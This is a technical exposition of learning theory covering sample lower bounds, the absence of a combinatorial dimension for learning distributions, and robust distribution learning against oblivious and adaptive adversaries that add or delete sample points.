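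With a single V, there is no such choice to exploit. The same procedure produces nearly the same distribution whether it is applied to samples from p or to samples from a random q. The proof of the lemma therefore works for any learner, no matter how much it knows about V.

### Le Cam's method

Lechner and colleagues credit the argument to a lemma for clean samples in *Lower bounds for distribution learning* (2025), by Shai Ben-David and Tosca Lechner. They add an adversary on each side and otherwise follow the same proof. This works because the proof uses only the distributions of the samples that reach the learner, so it also applies to oblivious adversaries.

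The underlying idea goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, whose method turns an estimation problem into a test between two hypotheses. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, sets it up with n observations that come from either P₀ or P₁, such as two Gaussians with different means. Anyone with an accurate estimator could use it as a test by picking the hypothesis closer to the estimate. But the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions of the full sample. If these distributions are close, there is no good test and therefore no accurate estimator.

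The total variation distance between m draws from N(0, 1) and m draws from N(μ, 1) is 2Φ(μ√m/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For m = 100 and μ = 0.1, the distance is 0.383, so every estimator of the mean errs by at least 0.05 on one of the two distributions with probability at least 0.308. To keep the distance at 0.383 as m grows, μ has to shrink like 1/√m. The two-point method therefore typically limits how fast errors can fall. It can't show that this class of Gaussians is unlearnable, and the class is in fact learnable.

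Le Cam's general version replaces the two points with mixtures over many targets, and Ben-David and Lechner's lemma is the case with a mixture on one side. Choosing good mixtures takes skill. Canonne (2026) explains one technique, moment matching, in *A short note on (distribution) testing lower bounds via polynomials*. In the birthday example, p and the random half become distinguishable because their repeats occur at different rates. Moment matching means choosing two random families whose expected numbers of double, triple and higher repeats agree up to some order, so the learner needs more draws to tell them apart.

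### Does confusion characterise failure?

Lechner and colleagues claim that robust learning fails whenever an adversary can make the samples indistinguishable. They do not prove the converse, so robust learning might also fail when the samples can be told apart.

The converse is false if taken literally, as a variant of the birthday example shows. In this variant, there are infinitely many separate blocks of points, with even sizes that grow without limit. The class contains the uniform distribution on every half of every block, but not those on whole blocks. This class isn't learnable, because for any number of draws, some block is so large that the draws reveal almost nothing about the half they came from.

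Yet no member of the class can serve as p. Let p be uniform on some half H. Any q in the class that is more than γ away from p has more than γ of its probability outside H, because halves of the same block are equally large and different blocks don't overlap. So m draws from q all land in H with probability below (1 − γ)^m, while draws from p always do. At γ = 0.1 and m = 100 this bound is less than 0.00003, so the two sample distributions barely overlap, whatever Q is. With an adversary that does nothing and has a budget of zero, α-robust learnability is the same as learnability, so this class is also a counterexample to the converse of the theorem.

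Using mixtures on both sides resolves this example, because two large random collections of halves can have all their members nearly ½ apart and still produce almost the same distribution of samples. This doesn't show that a two-sided condition would cover every unlearnable class.

### Why distribution classes have no dimension

A class of functions that label inputs 0 or 1 is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It also determines the sample complexity up to constant factors. In a 2016 survey, Ilias Diakonikolas asked for a similar measure for classes of distributions.

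Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, prove that no dimension characterizes which classes of distributions are learnable. They define a dimension broadly, as any rule, computable or not, that assigns a whole number or infinity to each class and meets two conditions. A class must be learnable exactly when its value is finite, and that value, together with ε and δ, must give an upper bound on the sample complexity.

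The building block is a target distribution that returns 0 with probability 1 − η and otherwise returns a uniform draw from an unknown set A of numbers between 1 and 4n. A learner needs at least n draws to guarantee an error below η/8 with a failure probability under 1/7. To see why, suppose A has 2n elements. After n draws, the learner has seen at most half of them. Some other set of the same size shares with A only the numbers already seen, and it was equally likely to produce the sample. The two targets are at least η/2 apart, so the learner can't be within η/8 of both.

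Infinitely many such blocks can be combined into one class, where block k has η = 8/k and a range of numbers that can grow arbitrarily fast with k. This class is always learnable because, for an error of ε, all but finitely many blocks lie within ε/4 of the distribution that always returns 0, which leaves a finite list of candidates. But the sample complexity can be enormous. If the range in block k is 8(2^k + 1), an error of 1/100 takes more than 2^100 draws, or about 10^30. The same construction can make the sample complexity exceed any function g(k), not just 2^k.

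A dimension can't keep up with this. It would supply one bound on the sample complexity for dimension 1, one for dimension 2, and so on. Let g(k) be larger than the first k of these bounds at error 1/k. This g eventually outgrows every bound on the list, and there is a learnable class whose sample complexity exceeds g, so no finite number fits that class. (A real-valued dimension could cheat by encoding the whole sample complexity function in its digits. Lechner and Ben-David exclude real-valued dimensions too if a larger dimension has to mean a larger bound.)

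### Conditions without numbers

One could ignore sample sizes and ask only which classes are learnable. Lechner and Ben-David consider countable lists of statements such that a class is unlearnable exactly when all of them hold. If a statement holds for a class, finitely many functions in the class must guarantee it, whatever else the class contains. The VC dimension fits this pattern. For each d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the statement is "the class labels some d inputs in every possible way", and 2^d functions are enough to guarantee it.

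No such list exists for distributions. To prove this, suppose one did. Let H_k contain all targets that return 0 with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise a uniform draw from some finite set. Each H_k is unlearnable, so the k-th statement on the list holds for it, and finitely many of its members are enough to show this. Combine these finite sets, for all k, into one class. Every statement on the list holds for the new class, so the list implies that it is unlearnable. But the class is learnable, because for any error ε, all but finitely many of its members are within ε of the distribution that always returns 0.

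In this construction, no two members of H_k are more than 1/k apart, so an adversary cannot confuse them at γ = 0.1 when k ≥ 10. Yet none of these classes is learnable, so any condition based on confusion would have to consider every γ, however small.

The 2023 result rules out only conditions that work at all scales at once. Lechner and Ben-David prove the same impossibility for classes of real-valued functions, and they note that this doesn't contradict a 1997 theorem by Noga Alon and colleagues, which characterises learning to within each fixed error. That theorem uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that assigns a separate number to each margin γ. The 2023 result left open whether something similar exists for distribution classes. In *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning*, Lechner and Ben-David (2026) prove that no scale-sensitive combinatorial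 characterisation exists either.

The theorems rule out combinatorial characterisations of learnability, the kind researchers have found useful elsewhere, but not every possible restatement of the definition. For example, the sample complexity trivially characterises learnability, because a class is learnable exactly when that function is finite everywhere.

Lechner and Ben-David show that, even if only classes with polynomial sample complexity count as learnable, no list of statements characterizes learnability if each statement has a fixed limit on the amount of evidence it needs. The VC statements do have such a limit, 2^d. This result partly answers the objection that a class needing 10^30 draws for an error of 1/100 is of no interest.

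Allowing for altered data does not avoid the 2023 theorems, which also hold for 3-agnostic learning. In this setting, the sample may come from any distribution, and the error may be up to three times that distribution's distance from the class, plus ε. This amounts to learning against an oblivious replacement adversary with an unknown budget.

### Where characterisations do exist

For a related problem, a dimension does characterise learnability. Dhanakshirur and Tewari (2026), in *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions*, study classes of functions that assign to every input a probability distribution over a finite set of labels. The learner sees inputs, each with one label drawn from its distribution. A set of inputs counts towards the dimension at scale γ if one can pick two labels and a threshold for each input such that the class realises every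 pattern of "above" and "below". "Above" means that the difference between the two labels' probabilities exceeds the threshold by at least γ, and "below" means that it falls short by at least γ. The class is learnable if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale.

The contrast probably arises because the inputs may follow any distribution. In their proof of necessity, Dhanakshirur and Tewari spread the inputs evenly over the set on which the class is most flexible. Lechner and Ben-David's constructions instead give the flexible part so little weight that it hardly affects the error. If the class limits the distribution of the inputs, the impossibility applies again, even for plain 0-1 labels. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proposed a condition for that problem in 1991. As *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) recounts, Richard Dudley and colleagues refuted it, and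 Lechner and Ben-David's theorem then ruled out every scale-insensitive combinatorial condition.

In *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable*, Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues (2026) describe a nice characterisation of learnable distribution classes as still unknown and in some sense impossible. Without using such a characterisation, they prove that every learnable class remains learnable under differential privacy, which requires that changing one data point can only slightly affect the probabilities of the learner's outputs.

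The method runs an ordinary learner on separate parts of the data, draws an artificial sample of ℓ points from each output distribution, and couples these samples so that most of them coincide. A sample that turns up many times can't depend much on any one data point, so it is safe to use. But the distributions of ℓ-point samples can be up to ℓ times as far apart as the output distributions. The learner therefore has to reach an initial error of about 1/(512ℓ), far below the error allowed in the final answer. A class that is learnable only down to some fixed error may not allow this, and an earlier counterexample to private learning was such a class.

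Theorems of this form, such as Ben-David and colleagues' result about added points, turn a learner for one problem into a learner for another without addressing what makes a class learnable.

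## Changes made before the sample is drawn

An oblivious adversary that removes points does more damage than one that adds them, even though the two can make much the same pairs of targets identical. Ben-David and colleagues prove that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds false points, with an error of about twice the adversary's budget. However, some learnable classes are not α-robustly learnable for any α once the adversary may delete a small part of the target.

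The proof for additions gives an algorithm that works for every learnable class. The proof for removals uses a class in which a single rare point identifies each target, and the adversary deletes that point.

### Trying every subset

An oblivious adversary that adds points turns the target p into the mixture (1 − η)p + ηr. Each sample point then comes from p with probability 1 − η and from r otherwise. The adversary must choose r before the draw, so it can't influence the points that come from p, and these form a clean sample. A learner who knew which points came from p could discard the rest and learn as if there were no adversary.

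The learner doesn't know, so it tries every possibility. Let A be a learner that works for the class on clean data. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Split the sample at random into two parts, S₁ with n₁ points and S₂ with n₂ points.
2. Run A on every subset of S₁, which gives up to 2^(n₁) candidate distributions.
3. Use S₂ to pick one of the candidates.

One of the subsets in step 2 contains exactly the clean points of S₁, so A returns a distribution close to p when it runs on that subset. Most other subsets contain false points, and A may return nonsense for them. If S₁ has ten points and one is false, A runs 1,024 times, and one of those runs uses exactly the nine clean points.

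The algorithm doesn't need to know η because it tries subsets of every size. S₁ only has to contain enough clean points for A, and twice A's usual sample size is enough when at most half the points are false. If more than half were false, an error bound of 2η would exceed 1 and hold trivially.

### Picking a good candidate

Step 3 is an instance of hypothesis selection, the task of choosing, from a finite list of distributions, one that is close to the source of a sample. As with the plain minimum distance rule, TV distances to the sample don't help. In 1985, Yannis Yatracos proposed comparing probabilities only on events that separate one candidate from another.

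For each ordered pair of candidates q and q′, the learner takes the set of outcomes that are at least as likely under q as under q′. This is essentially the set that the Scheffé test uses. The learner compares each candidate's probability for each set with the fraction of S₂ that falls in that set. It then outputs the candidate whose largest difference is smallest.

In this example, the only candidates are the two distributions from the beginning, p with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and q with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.3. The two events are "2 or 3" and "1 or 3". The target is p, and the adversary adds only 1s with a budget of 0.1, so a large S₂ has shares of about 0.28, 0.45 and 0.27.

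| Event | Under p | Under q | Share in S₂ | Mismatch of p | Mismatch of q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The worst mismatch is 0.08 for p and 0.05 for q, so the learner picks q. This is the wrong candidate, but it is only 0.1 away from p, which is within the guaranteed error bound of 0.2.

To see where the guarantee comes from, let q* be the candidate that A returned for the clean subset, let q̂ be the one the learner picks, and let D be the largest difference over the chosen events. For two candidates, D equals the TV distance, because the list includes the event on which those two differ most. Therefore

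TV(q̂, q*) = D(q̂, q*) ≤ D(q̂, S₂) + D(q*, S₂) ≤ 2D(q*, S₂)

The last step holds because no candidate has a smaller worst mismatch than q̂. The worst mismatch of q* is at most about η, since q* is close to p and only a fraction η of S₂ is false. So q̂ is within about 2η of q*, and hence of p.

Including the small terms, the error is at most 2η + ε. If the target is instead the mixture the learner samples from, which is up to η away from p, the bound is 3η + ε. So every learnable class is robustly learnable against oblivious additions, with α = 2 when the target is the clean distribution p and α = 3 when it is the mixture.

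These constants may not be the best possible, but there is little room for improvement. When the data may come from any distribution near the class, the best factor is 3 for a learner that has to output one of its candidates, even if there are only two, and 2 for a learner that may output anything. Ben-David and colleagues know of no such lower bound for additions alone. The minimum distance rule also had an error of 2η, but it needed unlimited data.

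### What the candidates cost

A list of 2^(n₁) candidates sounds too long for any sample to sort out. But the number of points needed for hypothesis selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Lechner and Ben-David quote a bound for N candidates and data from any source whatsoever: after

ln(3N²/δ)/(2t²)

draws, the error is at most three times the source's distance from the nearest candidate, plus 4t, with probability at least 1 − δ. For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 43,000 draws for ten candidates and 159,000 for a million.

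The logarithm appears because N candidates define fewer than N² events. For any one event, the chance that its share of the sample is far from the event's probability falls exponentially with the number of draws. The chance that this happens for at least one of the N² events is at most N² times as large, and a modest number of extra draws offsets this factor. Each doubling of the list requires the same number of extra draws, about 6,900 in this example. Starting from one candidate, it takes n₁ doublings to reach 2^(n₁), so n₂ has to grow in proportion to n₁.

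Ben-David and colleagues use these sample sizes, where m is the sample complexity of A on clean data:

n₁ = max{2m(ε/9, δ/5), 162(1 + ln(5/δ))/ε²}

n₂ = 162(2n₁ + ln(5/δ))/ε²

The δ is divided by 5 because five things can go wrong. There may be too few clean points in the whole sample, in S₁ or in S₂, A may fail on the clean subset, or the clean points in S₂ may be unrepresentative. The ε is divided by 9 so that nine small errors add up to ε.

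For coins, the method requires far more data than necessary. When ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n₁ is about 91,000 and n₂ is about 2.9 billion, but 185 flips are enough for the share of heads to be within η + 0.1 of the true probability with the same confidence. Added points can move the share by at most η, so an ordinary learner for coins is already robust. The general algorithm is useful because it also works for classes whose ordinary learner is not robust.

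The running time is much worse than the sample size. In the coin example, A would have to run 2^90,804 times, a number with more than 27,000 digits. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm is inefficient and argues that it would be unreasonable to expect an efficient one for every learnable class. The result is therefore about what can be learned from the data in principle, and whether a computer could learn it in reasonable time has to be settled separately for each class.

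One step of the argument requires an oblivious adversary. The candidates, and hence the events, depend only on S₁, and the clean points in S₂ are independent of S₁, so the shares in S₂ are reliable for all the events at once. An adversary that has seen the whole sample could choose its false points to break this independence.

### One clue per target

For removals, Ben-David and colleagues start from a family that is not learnable, the uniform distributions on finite sets of whole numbers. They then add a point to each distribution that identifies it. The resulting class, C_g, has one target for every finite set B and every whole number j. (Here g is an increasing function chosen in advance, not an altered distribution as before.) The target for B and j has three parts:

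- a common point, the same for all targets, with probability 1 − 1/j
- a uniform distribution on B, with total probability 1/j − 1/g(j)
- an identifying point, which belongs to this target alone, with probability 1/g(j)

With g(j) = j² and j = 10, the three parts have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The outcomes are pairs of numbers, so the construction can keep the parts separate. The second number shows whether a point belongs to a uniform part or is an identifying point, and gives the value of j. The first number of an identifying point is the position of B in a list of all finite sets.

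A very simple learner works on clean data. If the sample contains an identifying point, the learner looks up and outputs the target that the point belongs to, with zero error. Otherwise, it outputs the distribution that always returns the common point. It never infers B from the points in B.

Suppose the learner wants an error of at most ε = 0.01. The targets with j ≥ 100 take care of themselves, since the common point has probability at least 0.99 under each of them. For j below 100, the identifying point has probability at least 1/g(100), which is 1/10,000 for g(j) = j². The probability that it fails to appear in m draws is then at most (1 − 1/10,000)^m. This drops below δ = 0.05 after about 30,000 draws. In general,

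ln(1/δ) · g(1/ε)

clean draws are enough. By this measure the class is not hard to learn. The bound for estimating a single coin to the same accuracy and confidence was 18,444 flips.

### Deleting the clue

An oblivious adversary with a budget of 1/g(j) can delete the identifying point and rescale what remains. For g(j) = j², this leaves the common point with probability j/(j + 1) and the uniform part with probability 1/(j + 1). At j = 10, the learner sees the common point with probability 0.909 and a random element of B with probability 0.091. To get its error well below 0.091, it has to learn about B from the elements that appear in its sample.

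Lechner and Ben-David use these altered distributions in their proof that distribution classes have no dimension. If the uniform part has weight w and B lies between 1 and 4k, a learner with fewer than k draws can't guarantee an error below w/8 with a failure probability under 1/7. Both fractions come from averaging over the targets. The average error is at least w/4, and a sensible learner's error never exceeds w, so its error must reach w/8 with probability at least 1/7.

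C_g contains targets for every finite set, so k can be arbitrarily large, and any given number of draws is too few for some B. After the deletion, therefore, no sample size guarantees an error below w/8 for all targets. With clean data, 30,000 draws would have reduced the error to 0.01, and more draws would have made it as low as desired.

For a given j, the altered distributions all differ from one another. The failure arises because samples from many different targets look alike, as in the birthday example.

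Adding points doesn't have this effect on C_g, because the true identifying point stays in the sample. An adversary can add the identifying points of other targets, and this would mislead the simple learner, which accepts any identifying point it finds. But a better learner can treat every identifying point in the sample as a candidate and check it against the rest of the data. If a false one belongs to a set that is very different from B, too many of the other points will lie outside that set, so the learner can reject it. If the adversary removes the true identifying point instead, the learner can't reconstruct it from the remaining data.

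### How large the harm is

For g(j) = j², the forced error w/8 equals 1/(8(j + 1)), while the adversary's budget is only 1/j².

| j | Budget | Error no learner can rule out | Error divided by budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 0.00000095 | 0.00012 | 128 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000125 | 1,250 |

The ratio in the last column grows without limit, so no constant α can bound the error by αη + ε for this class. Taking j = 8(α + 2) is enough to rule out a particular α, which gives j = 24 for α = 1 and j = 816 for α = 100.

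All the errors in the table must be small, because a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the common point has an error of only 1/j, or 0.00098 at j = 1,024. The theorem rules out an error in proportion to the budget, but it doesn't show that a tiny budget can cause a large error in this class.

Lechner and colleagues use the same class against an adaptive adversary. They give the adversary a larger budget, 32/g(j), because in the adaptive case the limit applies to every sample, including those in which the identifying point appears unusually often. For α = 1, g(j) = j² and j = 1,024, the budget is about 0.00003, and the adversary forces an error of about 0.00024, eight times the budget.

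The errors can be larger if the class is allowed to depend on α. Ben-David and colleagues show that, for any α > 1, the function g(j) = 32αj² gives a class that is not α-robustly learnable for any positive removal budget up to 1/(16α), even if the learner knows the budget. For α = 3, this covers budgets up to 1/48, or about 0.02. At a budget of 1/48, the adversary can force an error of 0.125 by choosing targets with j = 1, which have no common point.

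So the learner can fail even when it knows the budget η. In general, knowing η changes only the constant. If there is an α-robust learner for each known value of η, a learner that doesn't know η can divide the range of possible budgets into small steps, run the corresponding learner for each step on fresh data, and choose among the outputs by hypothesis selection. This raises the constant from α to at most 3α.

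### From removal to replacement

A replacement adversary can do anything that an adding or a removing adversary can, and it can also combine the two. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class that is robustly learnable against oblivious removals is also robustly learnable against oblivious replacements. So no class withstands oblivious additions and removals separately but not together.

The proof uses the overlap between the densities of the target p and the altered distribution. If the adversary has moved p by at most η, this overlap has probability mass at least 1 − η. Rescaling the overlap to total mass 1 gives a distribution c. The adversary's change is then equivalent to removing part of p, which leaves c after rescaling, and then adding something to c.

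The learner handles the addition by trying every subset, as before, and one of these subsets consists of the points that come from c. The ordinary learner A may fail on this subset, because c may lie outside the class. But c is what remains of p after a removal, so a learner that withstands removals gets within about αη of it. Hypothesis selection then finds a candidate that is nearly as good.

The theorem gives a constant of 2α + 4 against replacement. The last line of the printed proof contains an additional distance, which can be as large as (α + 1)η plus a small term, so the proof as written supports a constant of only about 3α + 5. The conclusion holds with any finite constant.

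Together, the theorems sort all distribution classes into three groups. Some are not learnable even from clean data. Others, such as C_g, remain learnable under additions but not removals. The rest, which include the Gaussians with known variance, remain learnable under all three kinds of oblivious adversary.

If a class of 0-1 labelling functions is learnable when some function in it fits the data perfectly, it is also learnable when none does. A finite VC dimension makes the class learnable in both cases. Later work by Max Hopkins and colleagues extended this equivalence to many other learning problems, including some for which no characterisation of learnability is known. Ben-David and colleagues describe their own finding as somewhat surprising because of this equivalence.

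### Compression and privacy

C_g also settled a question about sample compression schemes. In such a scheme, an encoder who knows the target selects a limited number of points from a sample and passes them, perhaps with a few extra bits, to a decoder who must reconstruct the target approximately. Hassan Ashtiani and colleagues had proved that a class with such a scheme is learnable, but left open whether it must also have a scheme that tolerates altered data. C_g has a scheme in which the encoder passes on only the identifying point. It can't have one that tolerates altered data, because that would make it robustly learnable.

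Whether learnability under differential privacy implies robust learnability depends on the definition of privacy. Under pure differential privacy, changing one data point can multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most a fixed factor. The approximate version also allows a small additive difference. A class that is learnable under the pure version is robustly learnable against every oblivious adversary, with α = 3. A purely private learner with n draws and a privacy factor of e can handle at most (10/9)eⁿ targets that are all far apart, so a finite list of candidates covers the class to any given accuracy, and hypothesis selection can choose from that list. The approximate version does not guarantee robustness, since C_g is learnable under it by a learner that adds noise to the count of each identifying point and reacts only to large counts.

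### Is the example too contrived?

C_g is an unrealistic model of data. Each target has a rare point that identifies it, and the adversary only has to erase that point. Lechner and two colleagues, who all co-wrote the original paper, use the same class for a theorem of their own and call their problem "somewhat contrived".

The objection doesn't undermine the theorem, because a single exception disproves the claim that every learnable class is robustly learnable. It has more force as a question about which assumptions would exclude C_g and whether real problems satisfy them.

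Requiring that a class be learnable from few clean draws doesn't rule out this harm. The proof works for every g that grows faster than linearly, so the clean sample complexity can be as close to 1/ε as one likes. With g(j) roughly equal to j ln j, about 1,400 clean draws are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. But the harm then grows very slowly. The ratio of error to budget is about (ln j − 1)/8, so it reaches 10 only when j is around 10^35 and the budget is below 10^-35.

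The counterexample requires g to grow faster than linearly, so that the identifying point's probability shrinks faster, as j grows, than the weight of what the point reveals. Suppose instead that g(j) = 5j, and that the learner outputs the identified target if it sees an identifying point and the common point otherwise. If the adversary's budget is at least 1/(10j), the learner's worst error, 1/j, is at most ten times the budget. If the budget is smaller, at least half of the identifying point's probability survives, and the learner will see the point given enough data. So for this g the class is robustly learnable against removal.

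The construction also needs an infinite domain. Suppose there are only N possible outcomes and A learns the class from m clean draws. There are at most N^m different samples of that size, so A has at most N^m possible answers, and for every target at least one of them is close. The learner can list all these answers in advance and use hypothesis selection to choose among them. Deletions can't remove anything from the list, because it doesn't depend on the data. By the hypothesis selection bound for N^m candidates, this takes about m ln N/t² draws for an error of 3η plus a small multiple of t.

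For data points that fit into 64 bits, ln N is about 44. An oblivious adversary that removes points can then increase the amount of data needed for learning by a factor of roughly 44/t², but it can't make learning impossible. For images with a million pixels of 24 bits each, ln N is about 17 million, and the same bound is too large to be much use in practice.

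## Changes made after seeing the sample

Ben-David and colleagues proved that every learnable class withstands oblivious additions, and asked whether the same holds for adaptive ones. Blanc and colleagues had found that the two kinds of adversary have similar power in many settings, which gave some reason to expect that it would. Lechner and colleagues showed that it does not, by proving that C_g, the class in which every target has a rare identifying point, is not α-robustly learnable against adaptive additions for any α.

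Their result completes a two-by-two table. Each cell shows whether every class that is learnable from clean data is also α-robustly learnable for some α.

| Adversary | Removes points | Adds points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | No | Yes, with α = 2 |
| Adaptive | No | No |

The upper row comes from Ben-David and colleagues. The lower left cell follows from the upper left one, because an adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one. Suppose the oblivious adversary removes a distribution r with total weight η from the target p. The adaptive adversary then deletes each drawn point x independently with probability ηr(x)/p(x), and the remaining points are independent draws from the altered distribution. At least half the time, this deletes no more than ηm points, rounded up, and the adversary makes up any shortfall by deleting more points at random. So if the oblivious adversary makes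 a learner fail with probability above δ, the adaptive one makes it fail with probability above δ/2.

The adaptive adversary has to know the target to imitate an oblivious one in this way. Lechner and colleagues construct a different remover for C_g that doesn't need to know the target, and then convert it into an adversary that adds points.

### Deleting identifying points from the sample

Setting g(j) = 3,072j² gives a version of C_g with convenient numbers, and its simplest targets have j = 1. Such a target has no common point, and it returns its identifying point with probability 1/3,072 and otherwise a random element of its set B. A clean sample of 30,720 draws contains about 10 copies of the identifying point and 30,710 elements of B. The identifying point is missing with probability 0.00005, so a learner with clean data almost always finds the target exactly.

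The adversary can recognise identifying points by the second number of each pair, which is 2j + 1 for an element of B and 2j + 2 for an identifying point. Apart from the common point (0, 0), an even second number therefore marks an identifying point.

The remover deletes as many identifying points as its budget allows. If it has budget left, it deletes other points at random, so that it always removes the same number. Its budget is a fraction 32/g(j) of the sample, which in the example is 1/96, or 320 points. It deletes the 10 or so identifying points and about 310 elements of B, and the learner receives the remaining 30,400. The same rule works for every target in the class with this j.

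### Bounding the distance between the sample laws

The confusion theorem needs a target p and a meta-distribution Q. Let B have 32 billion elements, and let B′ be a random half of B, drawn according to Q. The target for B is p, the target for B′ is q, and both have j = 1. The TV distance between p and q is just over ½.

The two manipulated samples are nearly the same, for the following reasons:

- p and q give the same probabilities to the three kinds of point, so the numbers of each kind have the same distribution.
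- The common points, if there are any, are all identical.
- The elements of B reveal nothing unless one of them occurs twice, as in the birthday example.
- The identifying points do differ, but the adversary has deleted them all unless there were too many for its budget.

Therefore, only a repeated element or a budget overrun can distinguish the two sample laws. The distance between them is at most the sum of four probabilities: a repeat under p, a repeat under Q, an overrun under p, and an overrun under Q.

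Markov's inequality bounds the overruns. A sample of m points contains m/g(j) identifying points on average, and the adversary may delete 32m/g(j), which is 32 times as many. The number exceeds 32 times its average with probability at most 1/32, whatever m is. (In the example, a sample would need more than 320 identifying points when the average is 10, which practically never happens.)

The birthday calculation shows that 30,720 draws from the 16 billion elements of B′ contain a repeat with probability below 1/32. A repeat is even less likely with the larger set B. For a larger sample, p and Q use larger sets.

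The four probabilities add up to at most 1/8. This bound is loose, since the number of identifying points has the same distribution for p and q and the overruns could be counted once instead of twice, but it is enough for the proof.

By the lemma on confusion, every learner then has an error above ¼ on some target with probability at least 7/16. A 3-robust learner would need an error of at most 3/96 (about 0.031) plus any small ε. Because the lower bound on error holds for every sample size, with the same adversary on both sides, the remover is a universal 3-adversary.

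For other values of α, Lechner and colleagues choose j so that g(j) is at least 1,024αj, which is possible because g grows faster than linearly. The distance between p and q is then at least ½(1/j − 1/g(j)), and half of this is about 8α times the budget. For α = 300 in the example class, j = 100 is enough, which gives a budget of about one in a million and a forced error of 0.0025. The proof uses only that B′ leaves out half of B, but B′ is a vanishing fraction of B in the paper's construction, so the error could be about twice as large.

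### Turning removal into addition

For example, suppose one target produced the sample {1, 2, 3, 4} and another produced {1, 2, 3, 5}. An adversary that removes points can make them equal by deleting the 4 from the first and the 5 from the second, which leaves {1, 2, 3} in both cases. An adversary that can only add points can also make them equal, by adding the 5 to the first and the 4 to the second, so that the learner sees {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} either way.

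The adversary has only one sample, so it has to simulate the part it needs from the other. Suppose the sample came from p. The adversary first works out the core, which is what the remover would have left of this sample. It then draws a sample from a random q, conditional on the remover reducing that sample to the same core. Finally, it adds to the real sample the points that the remover would have deleted from the simulated one. If the real sample came from a random q, the adversary does the same with a simulated sample from p.

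In both cases the learner receives a core, a piece from p and a piece from Q, in no particular order. Given the core, the finished sample has exactly the same distribution in both cases, although one of the pieces is real and the other invented. The only remaining difference lies in the cores, whose distributions are less than ζ apart by assumption. Since the same random procedure completes both, it can't increase that distance. The two additive adversaries therefore confuse the samples as well as the remover did, and they add as many points as it would have deleted, so their budget is also η. (Lechner and colleagues assume η < ½ to keep rounding errors within the budget.)

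Suppose the target in the example is p. The adversary sets aside the 10 identifying points and 310 random elements of B, which leaves a core of 30,400 elements. It then picks a random half B′ that contains the whole core, and adds about 10 copies of the identifying point for B′ and about 310 random elements of B′. If the target is instead the one for B′, the adversary adds about 10 copies of the identifying point for B and about 310 random elements of B.

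| | Target has set B | Target has set B′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying points for B | about 10, real | about 10, added |
| Identifying points for B′ | about 10, added | about 10, real |
| Core elements, all in B and B′ | 30,400, real | 30,400, real |
| Further elements of B | about 310, real | about 310, added |
| Further elements of B′ | about 310, added | about 310, real |

A learner might choose the smaller set when two sets fit the data equally well, or it might count the points outside B′ as evidence for B. Each rule gives the right answer in one column and the wrong answer in the other.

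The conversion works for any class and any remover that confuses its samples. But it doesn't prove that every class that is unlearnable under adaptive removal is also unlearnable under adaptive addition, because it needs a single remover that causes this confusion, and a class can be unlearnable without one.

### Why the adversary has to see the sample first

The set B′ in the first column of the table is a decoy, a false set that the adversary wants the learner to take seriously. An oblivious adversary can also add identifying points for a decoy, but it must choose the decoy before the sample is drawn.

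If the adversary chooses a random half of B as a decoy before seeing the sample, about 15,355 of the 30,710 real points fall outside it. The adversary's budget allows it to add only about 320 points, so the learner can reject the decoy.

The adaptive adversary chooses a decoy that contains the whole core. Only the 310 elements it set aside can lie outside, and about 155 of them do. That is fewer than the 320 points an adversary could have added, so the learner can't rule out the decoy. (For C_g the adversary could do even better and choose a half that contains every element in the sample. The general conversion only makes the decoy fit the core.)

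The algorithm of Ben-David and colleagues fails against an adaptive adversary, which sees the whole sample before the learner splits it. The adversary's decoy therefore fits both the part that produces the candidates and the part that tests them. A larger sample doesn't help, because the adversary also sees the additional points and the class always contains sets too large for that sample.

An oblivious adversary, which doesn't see the sample, can delete identifying points almost as well as one that does, because every identifying point is worth deleting whatever else the sample contains. The conversion from removal to addition does depend on the sample, because it involves finding imaginary samples with the same core, and an oblivious adversary has no core to match.

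### One additive adversary for every learner

The construction so far uses two adversaries. One adds pieces from Q when the target is p, and the other adds pieces from p when the target comes from Q. A learner that knew which adversary it faced might still succeed.

In the example, a learner that knows the adversary always adds pieces from Q could tell whether the target is p or comes from Q. The sample contains identifying points for B if the target is p and none if the target comes from Q, so the learner only has to check for them.

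Lechner and colleagues close this gap by making the number of pieces from each source random. The new adversary chooses a whole number u uniformly at random from 0 to k. It then adds u fake pieces from p and k − u from Q, all drawn independently for the same core. With the real piece, the sample contains k + 1 pieces. The pieces from Q usually specify different halves of B, and the real one doesn't stand out among them.

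With k = 2 there are three pieces in all. The number that come from p has the following probabilities:

| Pieces from p | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If p is the target | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| If the target comes from Q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A count of 0 or 3 identifies the target. A count of 1 or 2, which occurs two thirds of the time under either target, gives the learner no information about it. The TV distance between the two rows is 1/3, and for general k it is 1/(k + 1).

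The distributions of the cores add at most 1/8 to this. The two manipulated sample laws are therefore at most 1/8 + 1/3 = 11/24 apart, and every learner misses some target with probability at least 13/48, or about 0.27. The proof gives a better bound because the number of pieces matters only when the cores agree. The distance is then at most 1/8 + (7/8)(1/3) = 5/12, and the failure probability is at least 7/24, or about 0.29.

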